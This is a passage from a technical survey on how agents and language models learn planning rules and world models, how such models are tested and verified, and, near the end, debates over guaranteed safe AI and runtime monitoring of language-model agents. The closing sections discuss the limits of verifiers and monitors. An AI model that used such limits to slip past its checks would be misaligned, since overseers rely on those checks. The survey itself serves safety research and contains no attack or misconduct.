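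An agent can also model a game without a separate modelling program. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra wrote a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. On non-public games, it scored 99.9% when the system preserved its reasoning between requests and 62.7% when it could keep only notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model, working offline, that kept files of the rules it had confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard.

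### Many programs fit the same record

A program that reproduces everything the agent has seen may still be wrong about the next step. The extreme case is a lookup table of past observations, which predicts nothing new. Bai and colleagues use their separate checking episodes to reject such programs, but this works only if those episodes contain situations that the other episodes do not.

Even sensible programs can fit the same record and make different predictions. One ARC-AGI-3 game has a hidden limit on the number of moves and shows how many remain on a bar of 64 cells. After one move, 63 cells are lit. Because the game rounds to whole cells, any limit from 43 to 127 fits. After the second move, 61 cells are lit, which narrows the range to 43–51. The true limit is 50, but a program that uses a limit of 43 fits the record equally well and will predict the end of the game too early.

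SAM's cautious rule can't be used here because it needs a list of possible preconditions, which can't be written for Python because a precondition can be any calculation on the state. These systems instead rely on the language model's bias toward natural rules, sometimes adding instructions to simplify. This bias usually helps in a world designed by people, but it doesn't prevent errors when the true rule is odd.

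### Does the language model already know the domain?

The rules of block stacking, logistics and many small games are widely described online, so a language model may recall them instead of inferring them. That is fine for someone who wants a planning model of ordinary block stacking, but a good result in these domains is only weak evidence that the language model would do well on a factory whose rules nobody has published.

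One way to test for recall is to replace familiar names with meaningless ones. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning problems with ordinary names and none when random strings replaced the names of actions, predicates and objects. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), Chen, Zenn and colleagues found that language models sometimes did better with meaningless symbols, for example when `(at dog kitchen)` became `(p2 o1 o3)`. Both studies gave the language model the rules and tested how well it solved problems with them, so neither directly measures how well it writes rules.

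Six and colleagues did test rule learning. When they gave the classes in Pinductor's state description generic names, they detected no effect on the programs it wrote, but performance fell as they withheld more information about what things meant. The language model therefore depends on that information, though not on the class names.

Renaming a familiar puzzle cannot rule out recall, because the puzzle keeps its structure. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and blocked web searches, but points out that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out after the public games and might recognise them from the screen. Unpublished domains are a better test. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* tests language models on some domains absent from their training data, and reports that feedback significantly improved the PDDL the models wrote. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on non-public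 games is also strong evidence that a language model can work out new rules, although the score measures play, not the accuracy of a written model.

Changing a rule while keeping the familiar names would test recall more directly. Suppose that in one warehouse, a truck can load only with its engine off. A language model that recalls the usual rules will omit this condition, but the first failed loading will expose the mistake. A relaxed rule is harder to notice. If a crane lets trucks load packages from the neighbouring building, an agent that plans with the usual precondition at(t, x) will never try it. The agent will keep making unnecessary trips, and since all its predictions will be correct, none will reveal the mistake.

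### What "verified" means

In papers about generated world models, "verified" usually means that a program has passed some tests, not that it has been proved correct. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) calls a program verified if it has the required form and runs on test states without breaking any declared invariant (a condition that must always hold). A second language model may also review the program. The paper states that passing these checks does not show that the rules are true.

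In their experiments on three small simulated worlds with known rules, the accepted programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps without error, while a language model predicting one step at a time got none completely right. A program has an advantage here because it does not make new random errors at each step. But when a weak model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, they all passed the checks, even though none had all the rules right.

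Other papers use "verification" for different tests. Zhu and colleagues' "symbolic planner verification" means that a planner can find a plan with the generated files. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "planner-verified executability". For Rodionov, verification means that the program reproduces every recorded screen. These tests can miss errors as serious as the omission of at(t, x) from the load rule.

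| Test | Does it catch the missing precondition? |
|---|---|
| The file has valid syntax and runs | No |
| No package is ever in two places | No, the faulty rule still moves the package from one place to another |
| A planner finds a plan | No, the faulty rule makes plans easier to find |
| The model reproduces all recorded steps | Only if someone tried to load without the truck there |
| The plan works in the true domain or a correct simulator | Only if the plan loads a package without the truck there |

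The last test is the strongest, but it needs either a correct model to compare with or an agent that can fail without serious harm. Even then, it checks only the plans someone has tried, not the whole set of rules.

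## Which experiments reveal a model's mistakes?

The most revealing experiments are actions for which models that fit the same data predict different outcomes, because any result rules out at least one of the models. If all the models predict the same outcome, the agent learns nothing from trying the action, unless the true rules are of a kind that none of the models can express.

An agent that picks actions at random rarely runs such an experiment. The larger delivery world from earlier has five trucks, thirty packages and fifteen places. If the trucks and packages start in random places, only about 80 of the 5,550 grounded actions are possible: 70 drives and, on average, ten loadings. A random choice therefore fails about 99% of the time, and seven in eight successes are drives, from which the agent soon learns nothing new. Once a package is on board, only one of the 5,550 actions unloads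 it.

### One action that separates two models

In the three short truck traces used to explain SAM, loading happens only at the depot or the shop, which are open, and never at the yard, which is closed. All three traces therefore fit both a model that makes open(x) a precondition for loading and one that does not.

| Action tried | Prediction if loading needs an open place | Prediction if it doesn't |
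|---|---|---|
| Load at the open depot | Works | Works |
| Load at the depot while the truck is at the shop | Fails | Fails |
| Load at the closed yard | Fails | Works |

The models disagree only about loading at the yard, which requires the truck and a package to be there. Starting at the depot, the agent can load the package, drive to the yard, unload the package and then try to load it again. Both models predict that the first three steps will work, so only the fourth is uncertain. If it works, the agent can remove open(x) from the preconditions for loading. If it fails, open(x) must be a real precondition, because everything else that loading might require was in place.

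Active learning of action models automates this reasoning:

1. Keep track of the models that fit all the results so far.
2. Find a state and an action for which these models predict different results.
3. Plan a way to that state.
4. Try the action and discard the models that were wrong.

The hardest part can be getting an action to work for the first time. If an action works only when ten true-or-false facts all have the right values, each failure rules out just one of the 1,024 combinations. *Autonomous Learning of Action Models for Planning* (Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, 2011) compares this to guessing a password. After one success, the agent can change one fact at a time to see whether the action depends on it, which takes at most ten more tests if the agent can set up the necessary states.

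### Choosing experiments with a planner

*Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning* (Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues, 2021) presents OLAM, an algorithm that learns while it acts and needs no recordings. OLAM learns preconditions from successful actions much as SAM does, but it considers only facts that must be true, not those that must be false. When an action fails, OLAM records which missing preconditions could have caused the failure, as VSLAM does.

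OLAM then looks for a reachable state in which some candidate preconditions of an action are false, skipping any set of missing candidates that has already led to a failure. It also looks for states in which a permitted action might reveal a new effect. For example, if a fact was false at every recorded loading, the agent needs to load once while the fact is true to find out whether loading makes it false. A standard planner uses the model learned so far to find a way to the chosen state.

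OLAM stops when it cannot reach any state where an experiment would be useful. Lamanna and colleagues prove that, from the state where it stops, the learned model allows exactly the plans that work in the true world. So if a planner that always finds a plan when one exists finds none, the goal is unreachable from that state. A SAM model does not support this conclusion. The guarantee covers only plans that start from that state and use the objects present. A false precondition can remain in the model if it holds in every state the agent can reach.

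Lamanna and colleagues tested OLAM in simulators of 23 competition domains. OLAM learned its final model from one small problem in 14 of them and needed at most five problems in the others. On average, 92% of the learned preconditions and effects were correct, and OLAM found 99% of the true ones. With random exploration, these averages were 45% and 63%. OLAM missed effects only in the Mars rover domain, where some actions both add and delete the same fact, contrary to one of its assumptions.

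In all 13 domains tested, OLAM's models were at least as accurate as those of FAMA, which learned from ten ready-made traces of ten states each. OLAM used between 1 and 96 fewer actions than FAMA in 12 of the domains, but 175 more in the rover domain.

### Effects that depend on the situation

OLAM cannot learn conditional effects or effects on objects that the action doesn't name. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a robot wiping a plate. Wiping cleans the plate if the sponge is clean but makes it dirtier if the sponge is dirty. Wiping also knocks over any can standing on the plate, although the command names only the sponge and the plate.

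Their algorithm, OHCAM, keeps several hypotheses about each possible effect and gives each one a belief proportional to

α^c · ε^m,

where c is the number of conditions in the hypothesis, m is the number of wrong predictions it has made, and α and ε are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. "Wiping always cleans the plate", with two wrong predictions, scores 0.01. "Wiping cleans the plate if the sponge is clean", with none, scores 0.5 and is therefore fifty times as credible. A wrong prediction makes a hypothesis less credible but does not eliminate it, so one misread camera image cannot remove the truth for good.

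OHCAM starts with the simplest hypotheses and adds conditions only where they might improve the score. To choose an experiment, it measures how much the hypotheses disagree about the result:

−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the total belief behind each predicted result. An even split between two results gives 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.47, and complete agreement gives 0. Since a revealing state may be several steps away, OHCAM imagines many short sequences of actions and adds up the disagreement along each, giving less weight to states it is less likely to reach. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, updates its beliefs and starts again.

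Jewett and colleagues allowed 100 actions per domain. The table gives the percentage of new, harder tasks that a planner solved with the learned models. The middle column shows results for the extension of SAM to conditional effects, which learned from 100 actions, mostly from expert demonstrations.

| Domain | OHCAM | SAM with conditional effects | OLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96 | 100 | 20 |
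| Maintenance | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| Briefcase | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| CityCar | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Nurikabe | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The SAM models failed because they were still too strict after 100 actions, and more data would relax them. OHCAM trades SAM's guarantee for speed. Jewett and colleagues prove that its search finds the highest-scoring hypothesis, but that hypothesis may still be false.

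The choice of experiments mattered as well as the learning method. Other learners solved more tasks when they learned from OHCAM's actions than from random ones. On a real robot arm, where about 5% of the data was wrong, OHCAM used 250 actions each for the plate problem and the magnetic block problem, then solved all 15 test tasks. A model without conditional effects solved 40% of the plate tasks and 20% of the block tasks.

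### Exploring before the symbols exist

When an agent has to build its own symbols, poor exploration can cause it to miss symbols as well as rules. In the original Treasure Game experiment, the agent learned from 4,000 randomly chosen skill executions. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (Andersen and Konidaris, 2017) let the agent choose which skills to execute in the same game.

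After each execution, their agent groups the states it has seen into symbols and builds a probability distribution over possible models. Its uncertainty, σ, is the average difference between a model drawn from this distribution and the distribution's mean. The agent looks for the sequence of skills that maximises

σ now − expected σ after the new observations.

It searches for this sequence by simulating many possible futures and giving a large bonus to any that contain a transition it has never observed. The bonus is larger the sooner the transition occurs, and in practice it usually determines which sequence is chosen.

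Andersen and Konidaris compared this agent with a random one and with a greedy one that always chose the skill it had used least in its current situation. In a game where a ship flies between four asteroids, the random and greedy agents spent most of their time around the first asteroid and rarely reached the fourth. The greedy agent chooses based only on its current situation, so it cannot plan a trip to an unexplored one. In both games, the random and greedy agents needed two to three times as many skill executions to see the same number of different transitions.

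In the Treasure Game, neither the random nor the greedy agent had obtained the treasure after 200 executions. Andersen and Konidaris point out that an agent with only that data would not know it needs a symbol for having the treasure.

### Questioning a black-box agent

Someone who buys a delivery robot may want to know what it can do but have no access to its software. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) describes a program that finds out by questioning the robot. The user supplies the predicates, and the robot supplies the names and parameters of its actions. Each question asks what would happen if the robot followed a given plan from a given starting state. The robot runs the plan in a simulator and reports how many steps it completed and the state it ended in.

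For each action and each fact that its parameters can form, the examiner has to fill two slots, one in the preconditions and one in the effects. In each slot, the fact can appear as true, appear as false, or be left out. Even two actions and five facts allow about 280 million models, so the examiner fills one slot at a time.

Suppose the learner has to determine what load(p, t, x) does to at(p, x). It asks what would happen if the truck and the package were both at the depot and the robot loaded the package. In the answer, the package is no longer listed as being at the depot. This rules out the models in which loading leaves the fact unchanged and those in which loading makes it true. If ten other slots are still empty, each with three options, then each option rejected here eliminates 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete models.

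The examiner uses an ordinary planner to find its questions. It builds a planning problem with two copies of the world, one for each competing model. The goal is to make the copies differ, or to reach a point where only one model permits the next action. Any plan that achieves this goal can be used as a question. If the robot cannot complete the plan, the examiner looks for a state in which the failed action works, then changes facts one by one to find the missing precondition.

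Verma and colleagues prove that the process always ends with models that behave exactly like the robot's own, provided that STRIPS rules over the user's predicates can describe the robot. They tested it on ten simulated agents with hidden competition models, including these five:

| Domain | Slots to fill | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 72 | 48 |
| Logistics | 216 | 68 |
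| Rovers | 1,476 | 370 |
| Freecell | 2,000 | 535 |

The examiner also learned correct models of two agents that answered with images, after 201 questions in Sokoban and 252 in a game with doors. For these tests, Verma and colleagues wrote the programs that recognised the predicates in the images. FAMA, which learned from random traces, sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy then rose and fell as it received more data, so a user could not tell when to stop adding data.

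Some agents' actions have random results. A café robot, for example, might pick up a can 70% of the time, run out of charge 20% of the time and do nothing otherwise. For such agents, *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) replaces fixed plans with policies, which specify an action for each possible situation. Its algorithm, QACE, has the agent follow each policy five times. QACE first identifies the possible results, then estimates their probabilities by counting how often each occurs. Five attempts would miss a result with a 10% chance 59% of the time, so QACE pools the counts from all the policies.

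QACE matched the best accuracy of GLIB-G, an earlier method that explores by setting the agent distant goals, with at most 4% as many samples. GLIB-G was slightly faster only for a warehouse robot with just two skills. Both examiners depend on the user's vocabulary. If that vocabulary has no predicate for the robot's battery, the learned model cannot include the need for charge, so its plans may fail. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to systems such as large pretrained models, using tree search to design the test tasks.

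The accuracy of the learned model depends on where the examiner gets its answers. A simulator that omits the slippery floor of a real kitchen will give the examiner a precise but wrong model. The examiner could instead ask an agent to predict its own behaviour, but the resulting model would then describe what the agent expects to happen, including any errors, such as an overestimate of its grip. Having the real robot carry out the queries avoids both problems, but the QACE paper leaves open when this is safe.

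### Why a useful experiment can fail

An agent using SAM acts only where every model that fits the traces predicts the same result, so it never runs an experiment that could reveal a mistake in its model. To relax a rule, it must either risk an action on which those models disagree or get the evidence from someone else.

In most of these experiments, a failed action does almost no harm, because the simulator usually reports that the action was impossible and leaves the world unchanged. A real robot that tries to load a package when no truck is there may drop it. Mehta and colleagues' method of planned exploration also assumes that the agent can always return to where it was, so their proof does not cover an agent that can get stuck, as random walkers do in Sokoban.

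An agent can limit the danger by keeping two models. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents NOAM, which does this for domains with quantities. NOAM first looks for a plan in a safe model. If there is none, it tries an optimistic model, whose plans may fail. If that doesn't work either, it runs a fixed number of exploratory actions. In nine domains, it learned to solve most test problems after fewer than 100 episodes, each starting with a new problem.

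Failures improve NOAM's optimistic model, but the paper proves that they cannot loosen its safe numeric preconditions. In the earlier farm example, a failed move from a farm with no workers doesn't show that a move from one with 12 would work. Only a successful move from a larger farm can extend the safe range, and the agent cannot know in advance that the move will succeed.

An agent can also skip experiments whose results don't matter to its goals. Mehta and colleagues call a model adequate if every plan it allows works and it allows at least one plan for every achievable goal of the relevant kind. Similarly, someone getting around a city needs only one known route between each pair of places and doesn't have to test every road. In *OPINE-World* (2026), which learns program-based models of ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent's attempts to reach the goal also serve as tests. When a prediction fails,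 the agent abandons its plan and briefly collects related examples before repairing the program. If it has no plan that leads to a reward, it can run separate experiments on uncertain effects.

When a mistake could cause permanent harm, even a few experiments may be too risky. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either do nothing, for a reward of zero, or act, for a reward of at most 1 but with no limit on the loss. If every situation is very different from anything the agent has seen, it has no safe way to find out when acting would bring a positive reward. An agent that never acts avoids disaster but gets no reward and learns nothing, much like a planning model that permits no actions.

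A person who knows the right action can provide the missing evidence. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives an algorithm for an agent that can ask a mentor for help in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The paper proves that the agent's average performance approaches that of the best policy, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, so the agent still needs to ask when a situation is unlike any it has seen before.

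## How can a learned model be checked?

A plan made with a learned model can fail for four reasons, and each needs its own check. Suppose a robot with a camera has learned the truck rules and plans to load a package at the depot. The camera system may report that the truck is at the depot when it is at the shop. The learned rules may contradict the recordings they came from, or they may fit the recordings and still be wrong about the world. Or the planner may have a bug and return a plan that the rules do not allow.

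| Link | A proof can show | Only a test can show | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data to symbols | Small changes to a given image leave the symbols unchanged | The symbols are right | Network verifiers, labelled images |
| Model to recorded data | The rules reproduce every recorded step | The recordings are right | Replay, plan validators |
| Model to real environment | What follows from assumptions such as SAM's | The assumptions hold, and the rules are right where nobody has looked | Trial actions, held-out traces, monitoring |
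| Plan to model | Every step is allowed and the goal is reached | Nothing further, for a finite plan | Plan validators, model checkers |

### Checking a plan against the rules

The standard plan validator is a program called VAL. It starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then checks whether the final state meets the goal. Validating a plan this way is much easier than finding one.

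The faulty load rule from earlier lacks at(t, x), so it lets a truck load a package from a distance. VAL accepts a plan that does this when given the faulty rules, but rejects the plan's first step when given the true rules.

The meaning of a passed check depends on which plan and which rules were used. Checking a new plan against the learned rules tests the planner, while checking a recorded plan against them tests whether the model fits the data. Only a check against the true rules tests the model itself. *Learning Strips Action Models with Classical Planning* (Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia, 2018) shows that an ordinary planner can also compare a model with recordings. It turns the two into a planning problem that has a solution exactly when the model accounts for the recordings.

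A validator can have bugs. Formally verified validators exist for the basic part of PDDL, and they come with a machine-checked proof that they apply the language's written definition correctly. Checking quantities is also complicated by the fact that computers round numbers. In their experiments with numeric rules, Mordoch and colleagues set VAL to tolerate differences of up to 0.1, so a plan that passed could still miss a numeric condition by up to 0.1.

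### Scoring the rules as text

If researchers have the true model M*, they can compare it with the learned model M line by line. For the preconditions of an action a, the syntactic measures are

precision = |pre_M(a) ∩ pre_M*(a)| / |pre_M(a)|

recall = |pre_M(a) ∩ pre_M*(a)| / |pre_M*(a)|.

Precision is the share of learned preconditions that are in the true rule, and recall is the share of true preconditions that the learner found. The same definitions apply to effects. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

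The true truck model has five preconditions and six effects. A model that lacks only at(t, x) in the load rule has ten of these eleven lines and no false ones, so its F1 score is 95%. The model that SAM learned from the three short traces has all eleven lines plus three harmless extras, such as not in(p, t) for load. Its precision is 11/14 and its F1 score is 88%. The faulty model therefore gets a higher text score than the one that makes no mistakes.

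Comparing the files character by character hides the fault even better. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a benchmark that uses the measure

similarity = 1 − Lev(X, Y) / max(|X|, |Y|),

where Lev(X, Y) is the number of single-character edits that turn file X into file Y. Deleting an 11-character precondition from a 600-character file leaves a similarity of 98%.

Published results show the same mismatch. Grand, Pellier and Fiorino (2021), in *TempAMLSI*, learned rules for actions that take time, and counted extra and missing lines as a share of all possible lines. The planner solved every test problem in a parking domain, where 5.6% of the lines were wrong, but only 55% in a domain about opening doors, where 3.2% were wrong.

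PlanMiner, the numeric learner without a safety guarantee, got every true-or-false precondition and effect right in the sailing domain, but none of its plans there could be carried out. Its mistakes were in the numbers, which the text score didn't cover. SAM's numeric version had the opposite problem in a Minecraft domain. Every recorded action happened before the agent made a pogo stick, so the learner made "has no pogo stick" a precondition of every action. The real actions have no true-or-false preconditions, so text precision was zero. The extra precondition does no harm as long as the goal is to make the pogo stick.

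Text scores also penalise a model for giving actions different names from the reference. When Aineto and colleagues gave their learner only the first and last states of each plan, it could assign the rule for stacking a block to the name `unstack`, and the rule for unstacking to `stack`. In a lift domain and a transport domain, none of the newly learned preconditions matched the reference, although the models accounted for every training example.

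### Scoring what the rules do

Semantic measures compare behaviour instead of text. Let app_M(a) be the set of test states in which the model permits action a, and app(a) the set in which the action really works. Then

precision = |app_M(a) ∩ app(a)| / |app_M(a)|

recall = |app_M(a) ∩ app(a)| / |app(a)|.

Low semantic precision means the model permits impossible actions, and low semantic recall means it forbids possible ones. These measures are easy to confuse with syntactic precision and recall, because a missing precondition lowers syntactic recall but semantic precision. A safe model always has a semantic precision of 1, so Mordoch and colleagues reported only recall for their learner of conditional effects.

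A second pair of scores measures how well the model predicts an action's effects. In states where the action is possible both in the model and in the world, precision is the share of predicted changes that happen, and recall is the share of actual changes that the model predicted.

The small delivery world, with one truck, one package and two places, has six states. Loading is possible in the two states where the truck and the package are at the same place. Without the precondition at(t, x), the model permits loading in four states, so its precision for load is 2/4. The last two rows of the table are for a planner that looks for the shortest plan, tested on the eight combinations of starting state and destination in which the package has not yet arrived.

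| Measure | Model without at(t, x) for load | SAM's model |
|---|---|---|
| Text precision of preconditions (average over actions) | 1 | 0.61 |
| Text recall of preconditions | 0.83 | 1 |
| F1 for all lines | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Semantic precision | 0.83 | 1 |
| Semantic recall | 1 | 1 |
| Problems solved, out of 8 | 4 to 6 | 8 |
| Plans that fail | 2 to 4 | 0 |

The faulty model's results are ranges because two of the problems have several shortest plans, only some of which work. The score depends on which plan the planner returns.

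Semantic scores also depend on the test states. With fifteen places instead of two, and every state counted equally, the faulty rule's precision for load drops from 1/2 to 1/15, while its text score stays the same. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, 2025) recommends test states that resemble those the agent will meet. Many states that can be written down can never occur, such as two blocks each on top of the other, and a model's mistakes about them may not matter. Mordoch and colleagues took 200 random actions in each test problem and made sure that a quarter were impossible, because a test with only possible actions cannot reveal a rule that permits too much.

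A model can predict well and still be unusable for a planner. Stern and colleagues describe a model that splits one action into many special cases, which may give the planner so many options that the planner runs out of time. They therefore also measure the share of problems solved within fixed limits on time and memory, and the share for which the planner returns a plan that fails.

For some learners, comparing the text of the learned model with that of the true model is almost meaningless. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (Reiter, Gebler and Geffner, 2026) describes a learner that infers each action's arguments as well as its rules, so a correct model may have extra arguments or list them in a different order. The paper defines a learned model as equivalent to the true one if both produce the same set of next states from every state of every problem.

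No finite set of test states can establish that two models are equivalent. *D-VAL* (2021) presents a tool that can prove that two differently written models solve the same problems, and tests it on 75 comparisons based on 13 competition domains. The tool cannot prove that two complex models differ. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024) uses a test that takes less computation, checking whether plans for a sample of problems carry over from one model to the other. A plan that doesn't carry over proves that the models differ, but they may still differ if every plan in the sample carries over.

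### When nobody has the true rules

Outside benchmarks, text scores are usually unavailable because there is no true model to compare with. Semantic scores require only that someone can try an action and see what happens. AMLGym's documentation page *Predictive power* lists a simulator and a set of test states as requirements for its software, which is based on Stern and colleagues' measures. Without a simulator, a company that runs a warehouse has to try the actions in the warehouse or rely on its logs.

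A learned model can be tested on logs that were not used to learn it. If 300 held-out traces all fit the model, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of traces from the same source would fail to fit it (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). This calculation assumes that the traces are independent. Steps within a trace depend on one another, so 30 traces of ten steps each are weaker evidence than 300 separate traces.

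The larger problem is that successful traces cannot show that a rule is too permissive. They can only show that a rule is too strict, because somebody did what it forbids, or that it predicts the wrong result. The model without at(t, x) passes this test on any number of traces, because no log of successful deliveries contains a package loaded from another building.

Detecting such a fault requires examples of failed actions. Grand and colleagues generated these with random walks, ending a negative example at each impossible action. They then measured how well a model accepted possible sequences and rejected impossible ones. In the domain about doors, the model classified every sequence of timed actions correctly, yet the planner found no plan for 45% of the test problems. This may be because planning needs long, unusual sequences that random walks rarely contain, or the planner may be at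 fault.

Another option is to build a small reference by hand. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) describes a system that learns PDDL from images. The researchers drew up maps of the true tasks and tested the system's plans in them. The maps cover only the parts of each task that appear in the data, so the tests cannot show what happens elsewhere.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) scores agents only on their behaviour, without comparing their models. An agent first explores an environment without any reward, then has to predict, plan or detect changes in a related one. The benchmark has 43 grid worlds and 129 tasks. Scoring only behaviour makes it possible to compare agents whose models have nothing in common, but a low score does not show which rule is wrong.

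### Model checking

A plan validator checks a single plan, while a model checker examines every state that a model can reach and reports whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the checker returns a sequence of actions that violates it.

Checking a learned model against stated properties can expose a missing precondition even when there is no true model to compare it with. For example, a person can state that a package never gets from one place to another unless a truck drives in between, without knowing the rule for loading. If the load action lacks the precondition at(t, x), the checker finds a violation in two steps, in which a package is loaded into a truck that is somewhere else and then unloaded there. The check finds only faults that violate a property someone has written down.

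Size also limits checking. The delivery world with fifty objects has far too many states to visit one by one. Checkers can often handle large sets of states together, but a result for fifty objects may not hold for fifty-one.

If actions have random results, a probabilistic model checker can compute the chance that a property holds. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that language models write world models in PRISM, a formal language that checkers such as Storm can read. The language model would then use the checker's counterexamples to repair the world model. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report a working system.

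### How far a proof about the model carries over

A proof about a model holds in the world only to the extent that the model is right. This is also true of ordinary software, but its model is easier to get right. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Such proofs rely on a fixed and known model of the machine, whereas a robot's environment is at best partly known.

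An imperfect model can still support some conclusions, depending on how it errs. A plan that works in a sound model also works in the world. If the model is complete, every state reachable in the world is also reachable in the model, so a proof that something never happens in the model also holds for the world.

SAM's models are sound but usually not complete. If no recorded truck ever drove to the yard at night, a model checker may prove from SAM's model that the yard is always empty at night. This is true of a truck that follows the model's plans, but another driver may still go there. To prove that something can never happen, the checker needs a permissive model, such as the complete one VSLAM builds.

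If a learned model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε at every step, the errors can add up, so its probability for any outcome after n steps can be off by as much as nε. Suppose a checker proves that, in the model, a delivery robot has a 99.9% chance of finishing 100 steps without a collision. If ε is 0.1%, the real chance could be as low as 89.9%.

Someone therefore has to estimate ε. Delgrange reports that current methods for measuring this kind of error are conservative and often assume a fixed source of data or a fully explored environment. His example is a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The model predicts the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. He argues that a verifier should mark such a route as uncertified until there are data about it.

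### Checking the symbols

Even perfect rules will fail if the robot misreads the starting state. For a neural network that recognises facts in images, verification tools can prove that no change below a certain size, such as slightly brightening any of the pixels, will alter the answer for a given image. The network may still be wrong about that image, or about a photograph of the same scene from a different angle.

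Proving that the answer is right is much harder. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), formal verification needs at least a mathematical description of the system, its environment and the property to prove. For a symbol such as at(package1, depot), the system is the network, which is available as a list of numbers. But the description of the environment would have to cover every image the camera could take of the depot, and the property would have to define in terms of pixels what it means for a package to be there. The robot needs a learned classifier because no one can write that definition.

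More can be checked when symbols refer to measured quantities. In the simulated playroom described earlier, the hand could stop just outside the learned region for pressing a button. A verifier that compared the hand's possible stopping positions with that region would find the mismatch, but it could not detect an error in the position sensor.

For images, the practical check is to test the network on labelled examples, but its accuracy on single facts can be misleading. The Blocksworld network classified 97.8% of facts correctly, yet if its errors were independent, it would get all 36 facts right in only about 45% of images.

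Some of the image network's mistakes can be detected without labels. If it reports one package in two places, it must be wrong, because that state is impossible. A mismatch between the predicted and observed states after an action is harder to interpret. If the rules predict that the package is in the truck but the network reports it at the depot, the loading rule may be wrong, the network may have misread the image, or the gripper may have slipped.

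### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs about a model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides assurance that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model.

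A planner that uses a SAM model is a small example of the idea. The learned rules are the world model, the goal and any forbidden facts are the specification, and VAL is the verifier. It works because someone supplied the right predicates and the world follows STRIPS rules. The proposal would need something comparable for environments where nobody knows the rules.

Critics focus on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that instead of solving the problem, the approach has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather identify specific threats and address them directly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson compares the proposal with the models engineers use to estimate the forces on bridges and buildings, and argues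 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach and names these two critiques as the most substantive. The original proposal already contains part of an answer. Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a full model of the world, only one detailed enough for the specification in question. Where possible, the model should include too many possible effects rather than too few. Such a model is complete in the sense described above, so safety proofs about it also hold in the real world. But a model that includes too much may make it impossible to prove that any useful action is safe, and someone still has to show that the model leaves nothing out.

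A reply posted under Dickson's essay makes two further points. The stronger one is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. For example, a warehouse with marked lanes and a sensor at every door is easier to model than a street. The other is that physics does have complete laws for everyday matter, in the Standard Model of particle physics. But a robot cannot work out from those laws where the forklifts are or what their drivers will do.

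Another objection is mathematical. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has, because some compliant cases are too complex for it. A verifier may still be able to certify a particular system, and the result does not affect finite planning problems, which a checker can in principle search completely. The paper uses the result to argue for designing systems whose outputs are easy to check.

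The proposal is still far from practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, finds that no approach is sound, complete, scalable and tied to real-world meaning while also keeping the agent useful. Translations into formal specifications, like translations into PDDL, can have valid syntax but the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them can give false assurance.

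Runtime monitoring, in which a program checks the agent's actions while the agent works, is the only method in the survey with proven use in deployed products. Its guarantees cover one step or a few. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete tasks safely.

### Do readable rules help people find errors?

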